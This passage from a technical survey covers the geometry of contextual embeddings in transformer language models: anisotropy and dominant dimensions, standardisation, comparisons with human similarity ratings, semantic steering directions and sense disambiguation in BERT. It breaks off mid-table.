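| Pair | Cosine, all coordinates | Cosine without the first coordinate |
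|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| cup, Tuesday | 0.90 | −1.00 |

With all three coordinates, "cup" seems close to both words, and subtracting a baseline leaves the gap between the two cosines at 0.09. Without the first coordinate the gap is 1.8. (Euclidean distance is unaffected, because a coordinate that is the same in both vectors cancels. It is 1.4 from "cup" to "mug" and 4.5 from "cup" to "Tuesday" either way.)

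In a large sample where the other coordinates average zero, subtracting the mean vector has the same effect as dropping the first coordinate. It isn't enough if the large coordinate also varies. Let its value be 13 for "cup" and "Tuesday" but 7 for "mug", with a mean of 10. Subtracting the mean gives (3, 2, 1), (−3, 1, 2) and (3, −2, −1), and "cup" is now closer to "Tuesday" (0.29) than to "mug" (−0.36). If the coordinates have standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, dividing by them shrinks the first one to 1 or −1. The cosine of "cup" is then 0.50 to "mug" and −0.67 to "Tuesday". Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation in each dimension is called standardisation:

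$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

### A few dimensions dominate the cosine

Real models resemble this example surprisingly closely. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. If all 768 dimensions contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average cosine. The table gives the actual shares for some layers of GPT-2 and BERT. The last column compares the cosines of the same pairs before and after removing the three largest dimensions. A value of 1 means that the remaining dimensions fully explain the variation in the original cosines.

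| Layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the three largest | Match after removing those three ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, input | 0.48 | 5% | 16% | 0.996 |
| GPT-2, 8 | 0.46 | 38% | 67% | 0.797 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.232 |
| BERT, input | 0.07 | 16% | 27% | 0.997 |
| BERT, 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 80% | 0.338 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.048 |
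| BERT, 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 70% | 0.214 |

In BERT's layer 11, a single dimension contributes 88% of the average cosine similarity and almost entirely determines which pairs count as similar. The imbalance is even greater in XLNet's last layer, where one dimension has an average value of 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

Euclidean distance avoids part of the problem in BERT. Removing the dimension with the greatest variance hardly changed the distances up to layer 8 or in the last layer, but it did change them in layer 11. In layer 9 of GPT-2, however, removing three dimensions produced distances almost unrelated to the original ones. Subtracting one embedding from another cancels any offset they share, but not the differences in a dimension that varies enormously from token to token.

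The dimensions that dominate the cosine affect the models' predictions much less. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions made almost no difference. In BERT's last layer, the mismatch between a dimension's effect on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller. The extreme values often occurred at full stops or at the first position of the input, so much of a raw cosine can reflect punctuation and position.

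### The layer profile after correction

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five largest dimensions. The average cosine similarity of random pairs was then at most 0.25 in every layer of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. Uses of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in every layer, including the last layers of GPT-2. The near-disappearance of self-similarity that Ethayarajh found in those last layers was therefore largely due to a few dimensions. This removes the main objection to the word-region explanation based on this kind of measurement. But these measurements still do not compare uses of the same word with words of similar meaning.

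With five dimensions removed, intra-sentence similarity rose steadily with depth in all four models, reversing the earlier trend in BERT. Words in the same sentence seem to converge, as expected from heavy mixing, but uses of the same word still remain alike across sentences.

Standardisation also improved the agreement between the models' similarities and human ratings of word pairs in nearly every layer, though not in the early layers of BERT. With the original vectors, agreement dropped sharply in the late layers of some models. After standardisation, the late layers did about as well as the middle ones or better. Subtracting the mean alone was enough in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also have very high variance, as in the second version of the "cup" example. These comparisons used vectors averaged over hundreds of contexts, so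 the results apply more to words in general than to single occurrences.

### Measurements on newer models

Recent transformers are still anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 decoders with up to 14 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models of 2025. The average cosine between random hidden embeddings from sentences in ten languages was above 0.85 around the middle of every model, and 0.99 or more in some layers of Qwen3. In one older model, XGLM-4.5B, the average fell to 0.57 partway through.

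In most of these models the cosine rose quickly after the input, stayed high for many layers and dropped sharply in the last two. This is nearly the reverse of Ethayarajh's curve for GPT-2. The Llama models in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* had a different profile, with a jump at the second layer, then a decrease, a stable middle and, in most cases, another rise at the end. A finding such as "late layers are more anisotropic" therefore doesn't generalize from one model to another.

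The measured cosine also depends on which tokens are compared. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared only the hidden embeddings of the last token in different prompts. The average cosine was about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, and it barely changed with depth. Samples that include every position can give much higher values. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found a cosine above 0.99 between any two tokens at the first position, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions.

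Holmström and colleagues also counted the directions needed to cover 98% of the variance (the spread of the vectors around their mean) at the layer where each model's languages seemed to overlap the most. Qwen3-8B needed two of 4,096 directions and OPT-6.7B, an older model, needed 3,477 of 4,096, although random pairs had an average cosine of 0.99 in both models. So the same average cosine can come from vectors that vary almost entirely along a few directions or from vectors that spread in many directions around a mean far from the origin.

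Directions with little variance can still carry a lot of information. In layers where two directions covered nearly all the variance, a probe using only those two could not distinguish the ten languages, but a probe using the other directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. The probes predicted a token's language, not its identity, but the result shows how the separate-directions explanation could be true of a model without being detectable in its raw distances.

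### Where anisotropy comes from

According to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), one account, from Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021), traces anisotropy to rare tokens. In training, each prediction raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others. Rare tokens are hardly ever correct, so training keeps pushing them the same way, and over time they drift in a common direction. Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the average vector removes nearly all the anisotropy.

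Godey and colleagues doubted that rare tokens fully explained anisotropy, so they tested models without a large vocabulary of rare tokens. Language models that take in and predict only characters or bytes were at least as anisotropic as ordinary ones. Most transformers for speech and images were also anisotropic, but most convolutional image models were not.

They then examined a single transformer layer with random weights. Its outputs were slightly more alike than its inputs, and adding a common vector to all the inputs made attention concentrate on fewer positions. During the training of BERT models, the average query and the average key in most heads came to point in the same or opposite directions. This increases the magnitude of their dot products, which allows sharper attention. On this view, anisotropy is a by-product of learning to attend selectively.

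The word "inherent" in the title of Godey and colleagues' paper is stronger than their evidence supports. Two of the image transformers were close to isotropic (their vectors pointed in many different directions), and Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they correlated factors without proving a cause. Timkey and van Schijndel's figures suggest that anisotropy has more than one cause. In GPT-2, random pairs of vectors have a cosine of 0.48 before any attention, which only the token and position vectors can explain. BERT starts near zero, so its anisotropy must arise in the layers. Holmström and colleagues mention another possible cause, the Adam optimiser, a common rule for updating weights in training. They suggest training models with a modified Adam to test whether anisotropy affects what a model can do.

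Rank collapse alone cannot explain anisotropy, because it acts within a single text, while the random pairs used to measure anisotropy usually come from different texts. A direction that all tokens share can't help identify any of them, so for the question of why tokens stay recoverable, anisotropy is mainly an obstacle to measurement.

### Distance along a curved surface

Even without anisotropy, twice the distance between embeddings doesn't necessarily mean half the similarity. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) derives a condition under which distances in a model match distances between concepts. The paper treats a concept as a set of values, such as the years of a century, with a distance between any two of them. A model represents each value $z$ by a vector $\phi(z)$ of length 1, and the vectors form a curve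 or surface, called a manifold.

Their main assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine depends only on the distance $d$ between them and falls as that distance grows:

$$\cos(\phi(z), \phi(z')) = g\left(d(z,z')^2\right), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. Since $g(0) = 1$, for a small step this is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. Each small step in the concept therefore corresponds to a proportional step on the manifold, and adding up the steps along a path gives

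$$L_{\text{manifold}} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L_{\text{concept}}$$

Distances along the manifold thus match distances between concepts, up to a choice of unit. Straight-line distances between far-apart points may not match, because the manifold can bend back on itself.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2. They used a part of the hidden embeddings that an earlier study had extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits vectors into simpler components. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order. The distances between them matched differences in the logarithm of 2019 minus the year (with a correlation of 0.99), rather than the number of years between them. GPT-2 was released in 2019. On this logarithmic scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is 4.6 times the gap between 1900 and 1910.

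In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, the distances between embedded dates correlated at 0.97 with their distances around the calendar, although the cosine became unreliable for dates far apart. The evidence for colours was weaker.

The logarithmic scale is plausible, since GPT-2's training data presumably contain more about recent years, but the researchers chose it after the simpler scale had failed. Many curves could fit, given enough freedom to pick the scale. The theory also needs features that someone has already isolated. A complete hidden embedding combines many features, and the researchers usually had to project their vectors onto a few directions before the match appeared. For whole words, the safest conclusion is that a cosine is more useful for identifying near neighbours than for judging which of two distant words is further away, and nearest-neighbour lookup requires only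 the former.

### Corrections for a fair measurement

A fair test needs a separate baseline for each layer, made of random pairs that resemble the pairs under study. If the related words come from the same sentence, the unrelated words should too, and they should be about as many words apart and have similar frequencies. Tokens in first position and punctuation marks need separate treatment because they produce many of the extreme values.

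The next step is to subtract the mean and check whether a few dimensions still dominate. If they do, standardisation is a simple remedy, provided that the mean and standard deviations come from a large and varied sample. However, it gives every dimension equal weight and so magnifies those that hardly vary, whether or not the model uses them. Reporting results with and without standardisation shows how much they depend on it.

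The average cosine is not a sufficient check for anisotropy. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, found that the vectors of ELECTRA, a model related to BERT, form several dense clusters that lie far apart. Its random pairs have a low average cosine even though the vectors are crowded. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a measure of the shared direction, the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors:

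$$\mathrm{MNR} = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_i h_i \right\rVert}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert}$$

For many vectors of equal length, the average cosine of random pairs is the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 0.77 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.6.

Neither figure measures how evenly the vectors spread around their mean. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) measures this with IsoScore, which is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and lower when it is concentrated in a few. But a single score cannot identify those few directions, as *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out about a later version of IsoScore. A researcher who wants to remove them still has to look at the individual dimensions or principal components.

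Rankings of neighbours are often more robust than average distances. Holmström and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how often a token's five nearest neighbours included tokens from other languages. Subtracting the mean changed this score by no more than 0.01 in any model. When they used one averaged vector per sentence instead, it changed by up to 0.127. For token identifiability, the most useful ranking would include other uses of the same word, words with similar meanings and unrelated words from the same sentence, so that each competing explanation predicts a different nearest neighbour.

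## Do words with related meanings lie close together? Comparisons with human judgements

The closeness explanation requires related words such as "cup" and "coffee" to have nearby vectors. Researchers can check this by comparing distances in a model with people's judgements of how related the words are. The two usually agree moderately well, but the layer where they agree best depends on how researchers obtain each word's vector. In BERT's last layer, distance follows relatedness quite closely, although mixing may have brought the related words together by then.

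### From ratings to a correlation

In the usual test, people rate many pairs of words for similarity or relatedness. Researchers compute the cosine similarity of each pair in one layer of a model, then put the pairs in order twice, once by rating and once by cosine. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If no pairs tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

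where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. For example, a model that swaps the top two of four pairs but gets the others right scores 0.8.

The human ratings are about words in general, whereas a hidden embedding belongs to one occurrence of a word. To get one vector per word, researchers give the model the word alone, put each word into the same prompt template, or average the word's hidden embeddings over many sentences.

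Averaging hides much of the mixing that makes the puzzle. Suppose that a word's hidden embedding in sentence $i$ is the sum of a part $x$ from the word itself and a part $c_i$ from the context. The average over $n$ sentences is

$$\bar{h} = x + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

Averaging a word's embeddings over many sentences mostly cancels the part peculiar to each sentence. With 50 unrelated sentences, that part typically shrinks to about a seventh of its size in a single sentence. Averaging doesn't remove what the sentences have in common, and "cup" and "coffee" tend to appear in similar sentences. Their averages could therefore lie close together even if the parts that come from the words themselves were far apart. Embedding a word on its own has the opposite problem, since the embedding then contains almost no context.

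### Similarity and relatedness in BERT

In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) averaged each word's hidden embeddings from BERT-base over up to 100 sentences. They then compared the similarity between these averages with human similarity ratings for 1,888 pairs of English words. The correlation was 0.503 at the input and peaked at 0.513 after layer 1. It stayed above 0.5 up to layer 4, fell to 0.361 at layer 9 and rose slightly to 0.390 at layer 12. For a Finnish BERT, the correlation fell further, from 0.466 after layer 1 to 0.286 after layer 12.

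The input embeddings did almost as well as the best layer, so BERT's ordering of similar words comes mainly from its table of token vectors. Attention improves this ordering very little and seems to disturb it in later layers. Similar words are therefore close before attention mixes information between tokens, but the closeness explanation works only if the same is true of related words, which these ratings do not cover.

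Averaging over several lower layers gave better scores than any single layer, while including BERT's opening and separator markers in a word's average made the scores worse. Ten sentences per word worked nearly as well as 100. The English sentences came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, where everyday words may not be used in their most typical ways.

A single average also blurs words with several uses. "Bishop" can be a priest or a chess piece, and the mean of the two may represent neither. Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, collected up to 100 sentences for each word from the British National Corpus and divided its hidden embeddings from BERT-base into $K$ clusters. They then took the similarity of two words to be the highest cosine between any cluster centre $\pi_j$ of one and any centre $\pi_k$ of the other:

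$$\mathrm{MaxSim}(w, w') = \max_{j,k}\ \cos\left(\pi_j(w), \pi_k(w')\right)$$

In this way "bishop" can be close to "rook" through its chess uses and to "rabbi" through its religious ones. The table gives the best result for each collection of ratings. Chronis and Erk number BERT's layers from 0 to 11, but the layers in the table are numbered from 1 to 12.

| Collection | What people rated | Best layer | Clusters per word | Correlation |
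|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | Similarity | 9 | 5 | 0.608 |
| SimVerb-3500 (verbs) | Similarity | 8 | 7 | 0.531 |
| WordSim-353, similarity part | Similarity | 10 | 8 | 0.826 |
| MEN | Relatedness | 12 | 9 | 0.793 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness part | Relatedness | 12 | 7 | 0.665 |
| YP-130 (verbs) | Relatedness | 12 | 9 | 0.715 |

Relatedness judgements always fitted best in the last layer, and similarity judgements somewhat earlier. The contrast is less clear for WordSim-353, whose similarity part also reached 0.825 in the last layer. MEN and SimLex-999 contain different words, and some sets of pairs are easier to rank than others, so the higher figure for MEN doesn't mean that BERT represents relatedness better than similarity.

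With clustering, the layers that scored best on similarity were towards the top of the network rather than the bottom. The upper layers therefore still held the information about similarity, which a single average had obscured. Clustering had little effect on the relatedness scores in the first two layers, made them worse in the next six and improved them considerably in the last four.

These results are the best support in the BERT studies for the idea that related words lie close together. But the closeness explanation holds only if the words are close before attention mixes them, and the agreement with human judgements is best after all the mixing. Mixing alone could produce this pattern, because "cup" and "coffee" take in much the same context. MaxSim picks out the two most similar groups of uses, so it may favour uses that share a context. Chronis and Erk did not set out to separate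 this effect from closeness that existed before the mixing.

Word vectors can show this kind of closeness without a transformer. GloVe, an older method that derives one fixed vector per word from counts of which words occur together, reached 0.801 on MEN. BERT reached 0.781 when Chronis and Erk used the same general settings for all the relatedness collections.

### Words with the same meaning in different languages

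Translations are a useful comparison because a word and its translation, such as "cup" and the German "Tasse", rarely occur in the same sentence. If their embeddings were close together in one model, direct mixing between the two words would probably not be the cause.

Vulić and colleagues used separate BERT models for different languages. The coordinates of two such models have no common meaning, so a raw cosine between an English and a German vector is uninformative. The researchers therefore trained a linear mapping on 5,000 translation pairs, then used it to look up the translations of 2,000 other words. They scored each word as 1 divided by the rank of its correct translation and averaged these scores, so ranks of 1, 2 and 10 would give 0.53.

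| Layer | English–German | English–Finnish | German–Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.310 | 0.309 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.367 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| 8 | 0.311 | 0.279 | 0.288 |
| 12 | 0.287 | 0.192 | 0.236 |

After mapping, a word's translation is often among its nearest candidates, most reliably in layers 3 to 5. For this to work between models that learned from different texts in different languages, their vocabularies must have partly similar layouts.

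The researchers also compared the layouts without training a mapping. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes two matrices $X$ and $Y$ whose matching rows hold the vectors of a word and its translation:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score was highest in layers 5 to 8. In an English–Russian test, it was much higher for true translations than for randomly paired words. Multilingual BERT, a single model trained on 104 languages, had the same kind of structure, with higher scores for English and German than for English and Turkish.

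CKA compares the relations between words within each language, so it can be high even when a word and its translation are far apart. If every German vector were its English counterpart rotated by 90 degrees, each pair would have a cosine of 0, but CKA would be exactly 1 because rotation preserves those relations. The result for the middle layers therefore concerns how the words of each language are arranged relative to one another. Even in multilingual BERT, where the languages share one set of coordinates, it does not show whether "cup" lies nearer to "Tasse" than to "coffee". The neighbour scores that Holmström and colleagues computed for newer decoders are based on direct distance, but they count any neighbour from another language, regardless of its meaning.

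### Which layers of a decoder reflect word meaning

A decoder has to predict the next token, which may compete with representing the current one. Liu et al. (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, looked for the layers of Llama 2 that best reflect word meaning. They took pairs of sentences containing the same word and used the cosine between the word's two hidden embeddings to predict whether it had the same meaning in both. They chose a cut-off for each layer on 638 examples and tested it on 1,400 others. Guessing would be right half the time, and people are right 80% of the time.

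| Source of the vector | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the word in its sentence | 12 of 32 | 62.9% |
| Llama 2, the word in a second copy of the sentence | 7 of 32 | 68.4% |
| Llama 2, the last token of a prompt that asks for the meaning in one word | 20 of 32 | 69.2% |
| BERT-large, the word in its sentence | 22 of 24 | 71.0% |

Repeating the sentence helps because the second copy of the word can draw on the text that followed the first. Accuracy at the second copy rose in the lower layers and fell in the higher ones. At the token just before it, where the model has to predict the word, accuracy kept rising with depth. Liu et al. concluded that the lower layers represent the meaning of the current word and the higher layers are used to predict the next one. The figures in the table use vectors corrected for dominant dimensions, a correction that improved all four results.

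This test shows where context meaningfully affects a word's vector, but not whether different words with related meanings have vectors that are close together. Accuracy in the best layers is also well below human level, so cosine similarity is a fairly rough guide to meaning even when comparing uses of the same word.

Broader evidence suggests that word meaning is not confined to any particular layer. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained linear probes on ten encoders and decoders, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, to predict 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and how pleasant people find what the word denotes. Each probe used a random sample of 4,000 words from a vocabulary of 9,966. They compared embeddings of words in isolation, embeddings of words in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" and embeddings averaged over 50 sentences.

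Every property was easier to predict from words in context than from isolated words, and averaged vectors worked best. The way the vectors were obtained also affected the pattern of scores across layers, about as much as the choice of model did. Isolated words gave more uneven curves with later peaks, while words in context kept 80–90% of the best score through much of the network. Frequency was easiest to predict from early layers, and concreteness and pleasantness from later ones. This order was roughly the same across models.

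The very last layer was never the best one, but the picture for the last fifth of the network depends on the score. Tikhomirova and Wulff measured how much of the variation in a property the probe predicted, then subtracted the result for randomly shuffled values:

$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}$$

By this score, only 7% of the best layers in encoders were in the last fifth, compared with 30% without subtracting $R^2_{\text{rand}}$. $R^2_{\text{rand}}$ is negative because probes trained on shuffled values predict worse than a constant guess, so subtracting it raises the score, most of all in layers where probes overfit badly. For decoders, the share was below 1% with or without the subtraction, which agrees with Liu et al. on the top layers.

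### Scales of meaning as directions

A word's embedding can match human judgements along certain directions even if its overall distance to other words does not. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared Llama models with a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. Respondents rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on scales between opposites, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. The analysis covered 32 scales, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale.

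The researchers put each word into four short prompts, such as "Tell me about …", and averaged the hidden embeddings of all tokens in the prompts. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, where early trials had shown a clear structure. For each scale they chose ten pairs of opposites, obtained a vector for every word in the same way, and averaged the differences:

$$f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(v_j^{+} - v_j^{-}\right)$$

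For the scale good–bad, $v_j^{+}$ might be the vector of "great" and $v_j^{-}$ that of "terrible". Subtracting one from the other cancels what the two words have in common. A word's position on the scale is then its projection onto $f$, which is how far its vector extends in the direction of $f$.

These positions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to over 0.8. The smaller model did slightly better than the larger one, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results. When people tended to rate words similarly on two scales, the directions for those scales usually had a high cosine similarity too.

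The 32 directions also overlapped a good deal. If they had all been perpendicular, any three would have accounted for 9% of their total variance. Their three main components actually accounted for more than 45% in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. Psychologists have long found that three dimensions, roughly good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive, cover most of the variation in human ratings of this kind. The space spanned by the model's three components matched the survey's well, but only the first component, good–bad, clearly matched its individual counterpart in the survey.

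To find out whether this geometry affects what a model does, Kozlowski and Boutyline ran a steering test. They asked the model questions such as whether it associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard". While it processed the question, they pushed the hidden embedding $w$ at the word's positions along a different scale, for instance towards "beautiful":

$$w' = w + 0.33\,\lVert w \rVert\,\hat{f}$$

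Here $\hat{f}$ is the direction of that scale with its length set to 1. If a second scale has the direction $\hat{g}$, the word's position on it changes by

$$w' \cdot \hat{g} - w \cdot \hat{g} = 0.33\,\lVert w \rVert \cos(\hat{f}, \hat{g})$$

With a vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.5 between the scales, a push of 3.3 towards "beautiful" also moves "piano" by 1.65 towards "soft". If later layers use positions along these scales to answer the question, the side effect on the answer should grow with the cosine. The researchers found this pattern across pairs of scales in all four models. They changed the vectors only at the word's own place in the prompt and read the answer at the end, so they did not simply force a particular answer. The side effect was much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but so was the effect on the scale they meant to change.

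The steering test is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the directions influence the output. The 32 directions span at most 32 of the smaller model's 3,072 dimensions, so two words could have the same position on every scale and still be far apart. At least 3,040 dimensions remain for directions that identify the word, as the separate-directions explanation requires. One could test that explanation by pushing "piano" along a scale of meaning and checking whether a trained probe still recovers "piano". Kozlowski and Boutyline did not run this test, and their word vectors are averages over whole prompts, not the hidden embeddings of single tokens.

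### A model's distances and its own associations

People and models may organise words differently. If so, a weak match with human ratings would be little evidence of how well distance reflects the model's own treatment of meaning. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing the hidden embeddings of eight decoders (7 to 14 billion parameters) with the same models' answers in word games. The vocabulary was 5,000 common English nouns.

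In the forced-choice task, a model was given one noun with 16 others and picked the two most similar or closely related to it. Over 313 rounds, each noun was compared with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model listed five words associated with a noun, 126 times per noun. The researchers treated two nouns as similar if the model gave similar answers for both. They then compared the results of both tasks with every layer of the model, using representational similarity analysis on 500,000 pairs of nouns. This method correlates the pairwise similarities of items in one space with those of the same items in another.

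The correlation with a model's hidden embeddings averaged 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association across models, layers and ways of obtaining the vectors. It was 0.20 for fastText, which has fixed word vectors, and 0.74 for the average geometry of the seven other decoders. Forced choice correlated more strongly than free association partly because all its answers came from the same 5,000 words, while free association produced many rare answers that few nouns shared.

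The models thus share much of their layout, and their choices reflect part of it. However, the game cannot show whether the layout follows similarity or relatedness, because the instructions asked for either and the worked example gave both "cat" and "leash" as correct choices for "dog".

How agreement varied across layers again depended on the prompt. When every noun appeared in the same prompt, agreement with forced choice was best about 30% of the way through the network. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged over 50 natural sentences, the peak moved to about 72%, and the average correlation fell from 0.43–0.46 to 0.35. They suggest that averaging blends different senses and topics.

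A fixed prompt may also make nouns easier to compare because, in a decoder, the tokens before the noun have the same hidden embeddings whichever noun follows. Only the noun's attention weights on those tokens can vary. The researchers subtracted the mean vector of all nouns, which removes much of this shared contribution and leaves mostly the differences between nouns. A fixed prompt is therefore a good way to study a model's vocabulary, but it shows little about how the model represents nouns whose context changes from sentence to sentence.

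### Why a correlation does not settle who the neighbours are

A token lookup depends on which vectors are nearest, whereas a correlation over all pairs depends mainly on pairs of barely related words, because most pairs are of that kind. A model can therefore score fairly well by placing "cup" nearer to "kitchen" than to "parliament", even if "mug" isn't the nearest word to "cup".

Even when cosine correlates with human judgements of similarity, a word's best match can be far from its nearest neighbour. As a rough example, suppose that cosine and human-judged similarity follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.43, and that people judge "mug" to be the most similar to "cup" among 5,000 nouns, 3.5 standard deviations above the average. The expected cosine between "mug" and "cup" is then only $0.43 \times 3.5 \approx 1.5$ standard deviations above the average, and about 330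 nouns would lie closer to "cup" than "mug" does. With a correlation of 0.74, about 24 would.

Schiekiera and colleagues also found that, of the five nouns nearest to a given noun in a hidden layer, 20% were among the five nearest according to forced choice. For the nearest 200, the overlap was 29%. Random lists would overlap by 0.1% and 4%, and the bell-curve calculation would also predict less overlap than they found, so the models do group words by meaning at close range. Some of the mismatch must come from the forced-choice game, in which each pair of nouns appeared together only once and a model could choose just two words per round. The overlap between the hidden embeddings of different decoders was much higher, at 51% for the five nearest nouns.

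All these neighbour lists contain one vector per word, so they cannot show whether one occurrence of "cup" lies nearer to another occurrence of "cup" than to "mug".

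## Does context sort the uses of one word by meaning?

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, found that the closest entries to "suit" in BERT's table of token vectors include both "lawsuit" and "slacks". Because one vector covers both meanings, they can only be separated using context. If the word-region explanation is right, context can move the legal uses of "suit" away from the clothing uses, but all of them should stay closer to one another than to any other word. There is good evidence that context separates the uses, at least in BERT, but weaker evidence that they stay closer to one another than to other words, especially in the last layers.

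### Nearest-neighbour disambiguation

Suppose that someone has labelled two uses of "bank", one in a sentence about a loan and one in a sentence about a river, and wants to label a third, "He fished from the bank". Nearest-neighbour disambiguation works like this:

1. Run the two labelled sentences through the model and store the hidden embedding of "bank" from one chosen layer, together with its label.
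2. Run the new sentence through the model and take the hidden embedding of "bank" from the same layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the new vector and each labelled vector.
4. Give the new use the label of the more similar one.

Here is an example with invented vectors:

| Use of "bank" | Hidden embedding | Cosine similarity to the new use |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "money" | (4, 3, 0) | 0.83 |
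| Labelled "river" | (4, 0, 3) | 0.96 |
| New | (4, 1, 2) | 1.00 |

The new use gets the label "river". With more labelled examples, researchers usually average the vectors for each sense into a centroid and compare the new vector with the centroids.

Both candidates are uses of "bank", so a correct answer shows only that context has moved the vector towards the right sense, not that the vector remains closer to "bank" than to "shore".

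### How well BERT's layers separate senses

Several early papers, including *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019), used contextual embeddings to disambiguate words. Coenen and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a word such as "die" and used UMAP to reduce the word's hidden embeddings from BERT-base to two dimensions. The uses of "die" formed separate clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, the position of a use reflected how many people had died. UMAP can make clusters look more distinct than they are in the full space, so the researchers also ran a nearest-centroid test.

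The centroids came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled words with their WordNet senses. The method chose the right sense 71.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always choosing a word's most common sense. Accuracy rose from layer to layer. The gain of six points is modest, but WordNet's distinctions are often very fine, and the method had to use the most common sense for words missing from SemCor.

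*LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) repeated the test on every layer of 14 models from four families, using 14,645 labelled words whose senses all also occur in SemCor. The table shows four of the models, each with 24 layers.

| Model | Input | Best layer | Score at the best layer | Score at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 53 | 23 | 75 | 72 |
| RoBERTa-large | 53 | 15 | 75 | 71 |
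| XLNet-large | 51 | 8 | 73 | 68 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 54 | 12 | 71 | 64 |

The last layer was not the best in any of the 14 models. In five of the six BERT models, the second-to-last layer was best, which differs slightly from the steady rise that Coenen and colleagues found. The input embeddings scored above 50 even though they contain no context. Some words probably have only one candidate sense, and a word's form can also indicate its sense, for example if one sense occurs mostly in the plural.

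Loureiro and colleagues also ran a harder version, in which the candidates were the senses of all words. The layers that did best on this task were consistently lower in the network than those that did best at choosing among the senses of one word. They attribute this to the information about the word itself in the lower layers.

Coenen and colleagues also asked whether a few directions carry a word's sense. They trained a linear map to bring uses with the same sense together and push different senses apart. With 128 dimensions, the trained map still gave 71.2% accuracy, but a random map of the same size did almost as well (69.6%). Sense information must therefore be spread widely enough that randomly chosen directions preserve much of it. With only 16 dimensions, the trained map had a larger advantage over the random one (65.3% against 61.0%), but it was hardly better than always choosing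 the most common sense.

### Joining two sentences that use different senses

In another experiment, Coenen and colleagues tested directly how mixing affects distance. They took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses. In one pair, a man "went to London" in the first sentence and "went prone on his stomach" in the second. For each sentence, they compared the word's hidden embedding $h$ with the centroid of its own sense and with the centroid of the sense in the other sentence:

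$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\cos(h, c_{\text{own}})}{\cos(h, c_{\text{other}})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the word is closer to the right sense. The researchers then joined the two sentences with "and" and measured again. These are the results for the last layer, with and without the trained map:

| | Separate sentences | Joined sentences |
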